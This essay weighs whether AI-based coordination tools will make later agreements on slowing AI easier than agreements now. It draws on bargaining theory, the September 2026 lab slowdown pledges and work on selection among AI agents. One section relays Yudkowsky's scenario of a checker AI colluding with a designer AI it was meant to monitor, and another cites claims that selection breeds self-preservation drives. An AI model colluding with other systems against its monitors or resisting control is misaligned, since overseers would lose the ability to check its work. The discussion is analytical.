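# Will AI Coordination Tools Make Later Agreement Easier Than Agreement Now?

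## Why parties that would gain from an agreement fail to reach one

Coordination tools are AI-based systems that help parties verify, negotiate, forecast or commit to an agreement. One tool might check whether a company is training a larger model than it promised. Another might hear from two governments in confidence and suggest terms both could accept. Some people argue that companies and states need not rush to reach agreements on advanced AI, because these tools will soon make agreement easier. Others reply that by then, competition among companies, states and growing numbers of AI systems will have left too little room for agreement, however good the tools are. This dispute about timing rests on the older question of why parties that would all gain from an agreement so often fail to reach one.

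Suppose two AI developers both believe that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and both would rather slow down together than carry on. Each also expects that slowing alone would lose it customers, staff and influence to the other and leave the danger much as before, so both carry on. Competitive pressure is what a party loses by restraining itself when its rivals do not. It hardens when that loss becomes too large, or too entrenched, for parties to accept restraint.

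Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. But competition, the prospect of very large stock-market listings and a White House unwilling to fall behind China all discouraged this, so the companies' proposals depended on joint action and, to an extent, on regulation. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of that month. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios) reported that eleven weeks after the first declarations there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

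The claim that neither developer will slow down alone needs a qualification, because Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Views differ on how much a party can slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat and probably keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that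 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. These views are compatible, since a party may be able to manage a short pause by itself and still need an agreement for a long one.

### What "now" and "later" mean, and why the difference matters

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. "Now" means the time before large numbers of AI agents act and compete in the economy, and "later" means the time after, though the line is blurry because companies already use agents. Waiting has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But waiting also risks missing the window, the period in which an agreement can still be reached and can still change the outcome. Early bargaining may also benefit from a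 veil of ignorance, since parties that do not yet know who will win or lose have reason to accept fair terms.

If the window for agreement closes, one possibility is what Guive Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Probably few of them would have chosen this result, but they had no way to decide collectively.

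A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future, provided the dominant actors could have agreed to it beforehand. An evolutionary future also need not be bad. In Hear This Idea's interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that the test is what people would have chosen in advance, because whoever lives in the resulting world will probably find it reasonable.

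Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

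Someone who puts each factor at one half gets a minimum of one eighth, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. Assadi doesn't recommend a particular figure, but he argues that a person can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident about at least one of the three conditions.

Assadi acknowledges that modern countries keep many practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as (in his view) tight restrictions on nuclear power, but argues that this freedom may be temporary. He attributes it to incomes that are far above subsistence for now, and to technology changing too fast for selection to settle on the fittest institutions. This forecast about the very long run is plausible but hard to test. His example of digital minds is the most relevant to AI. Software can be copied at will and perhaps edited directly, so competition could quickly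 change a population of such minds in ways that nobody had decided on.

### The cost and error of bargaining

Agreements can fail simply because bargaining is difficult. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war rather than a limited one. Leaders also lose their tempers, and complicated negotiations take time and skill.

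A slowdown agreed between AI developers would be complicated, and Anthropic's own rules show one of the difficulties. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait fourteen days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research. Two rivals would have to agree on how to make that distinction, and many others like it.

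### A bargaining range in numbers

Parties can miss a deal even when they bargain without effort or error. The standard account is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why rational states fight when both know they will suffer losses, since they could have agreed to the war's outcome beforehand and avoided those losses.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a fight, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A is better off with any share above 0.5, and B is better off with any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. The splits that give A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore form the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where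 p is A's chance of winning and the two c's are the costs. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that the parties do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon considers the last assumption a weak point in principle but a minor one in practice, because parties can add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that even when the prize is indivisible, there are still agreements that both parties prefer to fighting.

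For AI developers, "fighting" corresponds to an all-out race, and the prize is the leading position in the industry. However, only losses that A and B themselves suffer widen the range of deals both would accept. If the race also endangers everyone else, outsiders have a reason to want a deal, but that danger doesn't make the two developers more willing to sign one.

### How private information prevents the deal

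Private information consists of facts relevant to a deal that one party knows and has reason to hide or misstate. It can do harm in two ways.

The parties may disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its chances at 60%, but B knows something about its own strength that A does not, and puts its own chances at 70%. A then insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, but the prize is worth only 1.

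Even if the parties agree about the odds, A may be unsure how much a fight would cost B. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and thinks there is a 25% chance that a fight would cost B 0.1 and a 75% chance that it would cost B 0.3. If A demands 0.7, B accepts either way. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights if its cost is 0.1. A fight is worth 0.5 to A, so A expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 from the higher demand. This is more than 0.7, so A rationally takes a 25% risk of a fight that would leave both parties worse off than some agreement would.

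B cannot settle the matter by telling A the truth, because a B with high costs would gain by claiming to have low ones, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that costless announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not pick its demands at random. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state may also be unable to prove its strength without reducing it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at about even, while Russia's leaders were almost certain of winning. Japan could have corrected them only by explaining how it planned to fight, which would have spoiled the plan.

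An action that a bluffer would find too expensive, such as mobilising troops, does carry information, although it can also bring war closer. Anthropic's delay is a small commercial parallel. Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can audit the new one. But the critic believes some delay took place because Anthropic also mentioned it in its listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

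### How a commitment problem prevents the deal

Even if A and B know everything about each other, a deal can fail because one cannot assure the other that it will keep its word later. Fearon gives several versions of this commitment problem.

One arises when moving first brings an advantage. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and only 45% of the time if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will break any deal that gives it less than 0.65, and B will break any deal that gives A more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Both sides still prefer some splits to a fight, but none of these is a self-enforcing agreement, which each side would prefer to keep even though no higher authority compels it. This problem occurs whenever the gap between A's two chances of winning exceeds the sum of the costs. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough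 to cause a war alone. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible agreements and make other obstacles worse.

The version that matters more for a fast-moving technology is the one in which one side is growing stronger. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% today and 70% from the next period on, and the first period carries a tenth of the prize's total value. Once A is stronger, fighting is worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, so A can take 0.8 of whatever remains. The most A can offer today is the whole of the first period, so the most B can get from peace is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. Fighting today is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B fights. Both sides would do better than this with a lasting split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but A cannot credibly promise to accept 0.6 once it is stronger.

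Neither A nor B is mistaken or unusually greedy. B fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power cause several kinds of commitment problem. A developer that expects its lead to grow is in A's position, so other parties have little reason today to rely on its promise to share the gains later.

### Free-riding, and what the tools are for

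Fearon's model has two parties. With more, some can hope to free-ride, staying out of the agreement while benefiting from the others' restraint. If two developers agree to slow down, a third benefits from the lower risk and picks up their customers without breaking any promise. Climate treaties are a familiar example of this problem.

Each family of coordination tools answers mainly to one of the other three obstacles:

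- Mediators (neutral persons or systems that hear all sides and propose deals) and delegates (AI agents that negotiate for one party) would reduce the cost and error of bargaining.
- Forecasting tools would reduce error too, by showing the parties what is likely to happen with and without a deal.
- Verification tools, which check whether a party is doing what it agreed to do, would reduce private information.
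- Commitment devices, meaning anything that makes breaking a promise impossible or costly, such as a deposit, a contract or self-executing code, would ease commitment problems.

The matching is rough. A deposit is of little use, for instance, unless somebody can establish that its owner broke the agreement.

No family of tools obviously removes free-riding. Even a perfectly drafted, verifiable and enforceable contract binds only those who sign it. A party can make its own restraint conditional on everyone else's, as Anthropic did in its first pledge to slow down, according to Tech Trenches. This protects the party from being exploited, but it also means a single holdout releases everybody, which Tech Trenches expected to happen.

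People have solved the problem without advanced technology. Assadi recounts how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences in the 1970s, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. But they were a local group that could restrict who fished, and two AI developers cannot restrict a third. A legislature can bind every developer within its country, and Amodei wants it to, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". States have no legislature above them, so they would have to reward holdouts for joining or penalize them for staying out.

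## The case that better tools will make later agreement easier

Anyone who expects AI to become very good at drafting, checking and enforcing agreements has a reason to leave that work for later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the general form of this argument before criticising it. Suppose that most of the hard political problems from AI will arise only after someone builds superintelligence (AI far smarter than people). If that AI has the wrong goals, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it has the right goals, people can use it to solve them. On this view, the only problem worth working on now is how to give AI the right goals.

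Their example is drug discovery. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, there is little point in spending more today on searching without it. The extra effort helps only until the AI arrives, and its results are then small next to the AI's. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems are like this. For example, they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But they reject the argument when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or when people can solve it only for a limited time.

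Applying the argument to AI agreements assumes that the parties will still be able and willing to agree when the tools arrive, and that an early attempt would contribute little to a later one. The comparison with drugs makes both assumptions look safer than they are. A useful molecule will still be useful in ten years, but a rival who would negotiate today may refuse by then.

None of the writers discussed below argues outright that companies or states should put off an AI agreement until the tools are ready. A defender of waiting has to draw on the arguments of writers who accept parts of the case, and on the work of others, such as Assadi, who mostly report what could happen.

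### Cheaper deals

The economic part of the case goes back to Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without a regulator. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm to its neighbours each year, and a filter would cost the factory $60 a year. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay it between $60 and $100 a year to install one. The filter is installed in both cases, and the legal rights affect only who pays for it.

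Now suppose the transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding all the neighbours, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, come to 50. The filter saves only 40 on balance, so the deal no longer happens when the factory holds the right to pollute. Coase treated a world without transaction costs as a theoretical benchmark and did not think it described reality.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could bring reality much closer to the benchmark. He leads policy development for frontier AI at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent asks diesel trucks for a higher fee to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, everyone's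 agents drop the fee. If a factory wants to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition at once and name a collective price. He writes that legal work that costs $10,000 today "might cost pennies to compute tomorrow".

Even when bargaining is easy, people can misstate what they want. Krier considers a homeowner who demands an absurd price before letting a developer build nearby. He proposes a club in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Since every owner receives the same payment, he thinks nobody gains by exaggerating. But if every owner must consent, the owner with the highest figure sets the price for all and may profit from raising it. Krier also suggests a recurring tax on whatever price an owner claims, which makes exaggeration expensive. But states that bargain with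 each other have no authority above them to collect such a tax.

Krier acknowledges how much his system depends on the state. Courts must enforce the contracts that agents make. No price can deal with a terrorist who plans to release a pathogen, or with a discovery that lets one person threaten civilization. He also acknowledges a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu raised in his work on the political Coase theorem. Rulers cannot credibly promise not to exploit their power later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier answers that public prices and automated auditing would make abuse more visible and more damaging to those who commit it. He expects agents to start with office thermostats and parking disputes, and to reach disputes between states only "perhaps one day".

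Of these writers, he comes closest to saying that there is no hurry. He complains of a "rush to assume" that AI's risks require control from the top, and thinks that better coordination could make a centralised solution unnecessary. But an agreement to slow AI down does not fit easily into his scheme. Unlike a terrorist, who won't bargain, two developers can bargain with each other. But the danger is a catastrophe for everybody else, and he leaves preventing catastrophes to the state.

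*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes a more cautious claim about markets. It argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Because its time is cheap, an agent can open negotiations early, run many at once and keep going long after a person would have settled. It can also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer, but the employer can infer nothing from the question if every applicant's agent asks every question the law permits.

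Lower transaction costs don't guarantee better results, however. When AI lets people tailor job applications with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that they struggle to pick the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making comparison easy, which mostly didn't happen. They treat the net effect of AI agents on welfare as an empirical question and exclude superintelligence from their analysis.

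Some organisations are more confident. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, says AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Krier's essay thanks Obadia for comments, so their views are not fully independent. The research organisation Forethought thinks near-term AI could make it "much easier for groups to coordinate", find deals that benefit everyone and hold each other to account.

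Waiting for cheaper deals makes sense only if the cost of finding and drafting an agreement is a large part of what prevents one, agents represent their owners faithfully, and somebody enforces the result. It is doubtful that cost is a large obstacle for the leading AI developers, because there are only a few of them, they know who the others are, and they can afford lawyers. In September 2026, they endorsed a slower pace within hours of each other. Cheaper bargaining would help them more with the details, such as which research counts as safety research, and it would matter most if the number of parties became very large.

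### Secrets, promises and mistakes

Transaction costs in a broad sense include more than lawyers' time. Assadi notes that one can read work like Fearon's as an extension of Coase's argument. If rational parties would always find an efficient bargain without such costs, a war is a sign that some cost prevented one. The main candidates are private information and commitment problems, and Assadi surveys what future technology might do about each.

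Assadi is most willing to make a prediction about leaders' mistakes. Technology could in principle help people foresee the consequences of their actions, handle complex negotiations and control their tempers, for instance by letting leaders delegate some negotiating to AI assistants. Since bargaining well is usually an advantage, he expects, at least weakly, that people will get better at it.

Selective disclosure might reduce the problem of private information. The United States, for example, would struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing facts that might help an enemy prevent the retaliation. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi thinks such methods could conceivably let a state release all the facts relevant to a bargain and no others. MacAskill and Moorhouse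 criticize deferral but are hopeful about AI-assisted deals. They suggest that two AI delegates could tell each other everything, report only the agreed deal and erase the rest from their memories.

In the earlier example of A and B, disclosure could remove the risk of a fight. A did not know whether a fight would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, so it demanded 0.9 and accepted a 25% risk of a fight. If B could prove its cost, A would demand 0.7 from a B with low costs and 0.9 from a B with high costs, and B would accept in both cases. A's expected return would rise from 0.8 to 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.85.

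B, however, would gain nothing. With low costs it would receive 0.3, which is what the fight was worth to it, and with high costs it would receive 0.1 as before. A takes the whole saving because only A makes an offer. Unless B can secure part of the saving, it has little reason to adopt a tool that exposes its secrets, even if the tool works perfectly.

Some facts are harder to disclose because they exist only in a leader's head, such as how firm that leader would be in a crisis. Reliable lie detectors would help, but current ones are apparently not very reliable. Assadi expects future actors to go to some trouble to be more transparent, much as people today do to keep a good reputation. He also warns that technology might improve deception instead, and thinks nobody should be very confident about which effect will be stronger.

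Several devices might strengthen commitments. Jon Hovi and collaborators have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties place large sums in escrow as security for their compliance, and Assadi sees no reason in principle why a peace treaty couldn't work the same way. Cryptographic escrow services, which need no bank or government, already exist, although they typically serve ransomware gangs and other criminals. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest a more speculative device, the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement.

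In the earlier example of shifting power, B fought because A could not promise to accept 0.6 once it had grown stronger. If A could bind itself, a lasting split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would leave each side 0.1 better off than fighting. A therefore has a good reason to want a device that restrains it, unlike a party whose secrets a disclosure tool reveals.

Rivals who build such a device together must be able to trust it, and the Underhanded C Contest, which Assadi describes, shows why this is hard. Entrants hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent to expert readers. The 2015 contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation, used a disarmament scenario. The program had to compare an object with a trusted reference and report only whether it was similar enough to count as a nuclear weapon. The winning entry changed the number of bytes under analysis,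 so that an object with very little fissile material could pass. A state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, points out that a programming language suited to formal proof might have blocked this trick, but that the parties could still misinterpret what their shared program does.

The tools in this survey must work against opponents who are trying to defeat them. Removing one obstacle may also leave another in place, since parties that have disclosed everything to each other can still face a commitment problem.

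### AIs that can read one another's code

A more radical argument is that very advanced AIs will coordinate with each other almost perfectly. Assadi reports that this view is somewhat common among futurist writers. An AI could modify itself so that it has to keep a promise, then share its code to prove that it will. This would deal with both private information and commitment problems.

In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that any "system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, people ask one AI to check another's designs for microscopic machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that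 commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, the two will collude despite their different goals.

Yudkowsky means this as a warning. Humans cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they cannot take part in such deals, and he expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. His claim supports waiting only if the AIs would bargain on behalf of people, which he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to ensure, and if the danger an agreement is meant to prevent will not arrive before AIs this capable do.

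Assadi questions the premise about code. If advanced AI resembles a vastly larger version of today's machine learning systems, its behaviour will come mostly from huge numbers of learned parameters rather than from written instructions. It may then find its "code" little easier to understand or change at will than humans find their own brains. Even if such a system shared every parameter, both it and the recipient might be unable to tell whether it would keep its word.

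Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of current systems, but he is talking about human readers, and a superintelligence might read them better. He also has in mind AIs that reason probabilistically about each other's code, which may not require understanding it completely. Assadi allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent so they can coordinate better. Assadi's reply therefore leaves near-perfect coordination possible but removes much of the reason to be confident in it.

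### Parties with less to fight over

Later agreement might also be easier because what the parties want may change by then. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who disagree largely about which policies work. Better social science might lead them to agree, though he offers this only as a possibility. It would not help where people's values differ.

Greater wealth could reduce conflict even if nobody's values change. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make the world so rich that a guaranteed 80% of the total would be much more desirable than an 80% chance of having all of it and a 20% chance of having nothing. They also cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety. Ben Garfinkel, whom Assadi quotes, points out that greater wealth gives people more to steal from their neighbours but also makes them care less about each additional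 dollar. He argues from empirical evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first.

Suppose two parties each have wealth w and can either keep it or fight, with the winner taking everything except 1 unit, which the loser keeps. If each party values wealth at its logarithm, fighting is worthwhile only when the chance of winning exceeds ln(w) / ln(2w − 1). That threshold is about 63% at w = 2 and about 87% at w = 100, so much richer parties need to be much surer of victory before they attack.

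The result depends entirely on the assumption that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. If each extra unit of wealth were worth as much as the last, the threshold would be 50% however rich the parties became. Assadi cautions that rapidly diminishing satisfaction is a contingent fact about modern human psychology. If it changes, or if future decision-makers do not share it, greater wealth gives no reason to expect better coordination. Even today, diminishing satisfaction may not describe a company or state that cares more about being ahead of its rivals than about how much it has.

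MacAskill and Moorhouse add that abundance may not be widely shared, and that it will encourage cooperation only if decision-makers know what is coming. But if they know, they can respond before they become rich. Two governments that expected an enormous gain from a well-managed transition would already have reason to settle for a guaranteed share of that gain.

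## The case that agreement becomes harder while the tools are awaited

Such a settlement may be possible only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which waiting for better AI fails, and an agreement between rivals about advanced AI seems to meet most of them.

### Early dangers, early rules and slow institutions

A danger may arrive before the AI that could help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people who use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A more capable AI might later find a way to restore the balance of power, but it would belong to the people who had taken control. An agreement against such uses of AI would therefore have to be made before anyone takes control.

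Rules made early also tend to last, so anyone who waits for better tools may have to bargain under rules that others have already written. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could influence how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and point out that the last significant one stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

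Better AI would not necessarily make institutions much faster either. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least fifteen days in advance. Even an AI that drafted perfect documents would not shorten that notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people think and learn no faster than before. At ten times the usual pace, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would arrive after fifty years' worth of technological change. This part of the argument is weaker if AI speeds up research less than they expect.

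### A certain fifth, or a one-in-five chance of everything

Agreement also becomes harder as the parties learn who is likely to win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that whoever gets it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a party would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having it all. But once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

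Whether the guarantee is better than the gamble depends on how much a party values each additional slice. Suppose a share x is worth √x to the party, a concave function, so each extra slice adds less value than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of the whole is worth only 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2. The party would prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble, since √0.04 is also 0.2.

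Suppose two rivals, A and B, both value shares in this way, and A wins the race with probability p. A accepts any share above p², and B accepts any share above (1 − p)². The bargaining range is therefore 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p), wide, and it shrinks as the winner becomes clearer.

| A's chance of winning | Least that B would accept | Most that A would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
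| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

So uncertainty about who will win fades gradually. As A pulls further ahead, B can hope for less, but some deal remains possible until A is certain to win.

The result depends on the square root. If each slice were worth as much as the last, the guarantee and the gamble would both be worth 0.2, and neither party would have a reason to prefer a deal. A party that cares mainly about dominance might value a share at x², in which case the guarantee is worth only 0.04 and the gamble, still worth 0.2, is better. Economists measure aversion to gambles with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American federal guidelines that assumed 1.4. At that level any guaranteed share beats a gamble that could leave nothing, though the guidelines were about ordinary costs and benefits,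 not power.

Overconfidence can prevent this deal, as it did in Fearon's model, because two rivals who each put their own chances at 80% would each demand at least 64%. A veil of ignorance therefore helps only parties that realise they don't know who will come out ahead.

Even if both sides prefer the guarantee, they still face Fearon's commitment problem, which can be dangerous as well as wasteful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that states have more reason to start a preventive war if their rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate them.

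But an imperfect promise can be enough. Suppose the parties agree on 80% for A and 20% for B, each intends to keep its own word, and a broken promise leaves the loser with nothing. If B thinks A will keep its word with probability q, signing is worth (0.2 + 0.8q) × √0.2 to B. This is more than the 0.2 that B expects from the race if q is above about 31%. For A, signing is better than racing if it thinks B will keep its word with a probability above about 47%.

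It is unclear whether a state should put even that much trust in a rival with superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such credible commitments "very challenging" and suggest that AI could help to make them. If so, the rivals may need a tool they don't yet have to make a deal they can't safely postpone. This is a serious weakness in the case for acting early, and it applies most to promises about what happens after the race. A promise to slow down this year requires each side to trust the other for a much shorter time.

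### More parties, faster changes and selection

So far there have been few parties. The spread of AI agents could add many more, because agents are cheap to copy and may trade, invest and negotiate for a wide range of owners.

Lower bargaining costs might not help such a large group. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that decide how much of their work to automate. Each firm's automation harms the other firms through the product market, so together they automate more than is good for them. Bargaining between a firm and its workers reduces the excess but leaves a remainder proportional to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of firms. This factor is 0.5 with two firms and 0.99 with a hundred. A coalition of all the firms could remove the remainder, but each firm does better by automating, regardless of what the others do, "even with costless negotiation". This free-riding directly challenges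 Krier's hope that agents will solve such problems by lowering the cost of bargaining.

Competition may also change the agents themselves. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. Natural selection requires that agents vary, that copies resemble their originals, and that some agents are copied more than others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created these conditions in populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for money. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

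In one market, agents paid a heavy fine for each wrong answer, and their accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, agents paid for every token (a small piece of text) they produced and nothing for mistakes. They came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents could not have chosen to cut corners, because they had no information about the payment rules and no memory of earlier rounds. Accuracy did not fall when the experimenters replaced agents at random, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the drop.

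Bad arithmetic is very different from a drive for dominance, and selection in the first market gave customers exactly what they wanted. But the experiment does suggest that a trait nobody rewards can disappear quickly if it puts an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that honours an agreement to its own disadvantage may be in the same position as an accurate agent in the second market, unless somebody rewards it for keeping its word or penalizes others for breaking theirs.

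Several writers doubt that selection will make AI selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks's argument that it will. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, because people choose helpful and unaggressive systems, and he expects this to continue even in a highly competitive race. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that AI is selected to be useful and is more likely to flatter its users than to try to control them.

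Much depends on who decides which systems get copied. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment determines what is selected. The comparison with dogs fits the breeder scenario. People are still the breeders, since they allocate the computing resources, but *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that as AIs design their successors, it will matter more how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. People might not notice this change in time. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), many generations of AI pass within one human generation, and the good behaviour people see early on may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

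A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on Müller and colleagues' work calls for centralised human control over AI reproduction. Rival states would need an agreement to establish such control, and keeping control of copying would be much easier than recovering it. The argument from selection is therefore a strong reason to settle this matter early. It is less relevant to other agreements, such as how to divide the gains.

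### People's bargaining power

Companies and governments may need outside pressure before they agree to restrain themselves, and AI could weaken the people who apply that pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits funded most of the budget, and AI ran most of the security forces, a government would lose less by ignoring its voters.

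Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and can be more independent of their citizens. Sharing out the wealth from AI wouldn't restore the old relationship, because the state would no longer depend on the people it supports. Much smaller groups could lose influence in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they expect most of this influence to vanish once AI automates the researchers' own work.

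The measures that might protect people also become harder for one country to adopt alone. A country that insists on human oversight or taxes AI heavily may fall behind one that doesn't, so Kulveit and colleagues think success will depend on international coordination "in the face of increasing pressures". *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and concludes that legislatures should pass it before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. These arguments are compatible with building coordination tools, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in forecasting, AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining.

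It is uncertain how far people's influence would decline. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a weak objection on its own, since Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Jedlička (2026) makes a better objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that their account includes only feedback that worsens the decline, and leaves out the conflict and organised opposition the decline would probably provoke. If he is right, public pressure for an agreement could be stronger in a few years than it is today, at least while governments still need the public.

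### Late bargains, crises and early mistakes

Unequal parties do reach agreements, sometimes long after one of them has pulled ahead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, more than two decades after the first atomic bomb. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In Fearon's model too, a weak party gets something as long as fighting it would harm the stronger party.

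The winner of an AI race would have some reason to share unless its victory were complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be. If it weren't, the other states might together be able to resist domination and catch up in time, and there would still be something to negotiate. But those states would probably get worse terms than they could have had earlier. Waiting is therefore riskier for a likely loser than for a likely winner, which may be content to wait.

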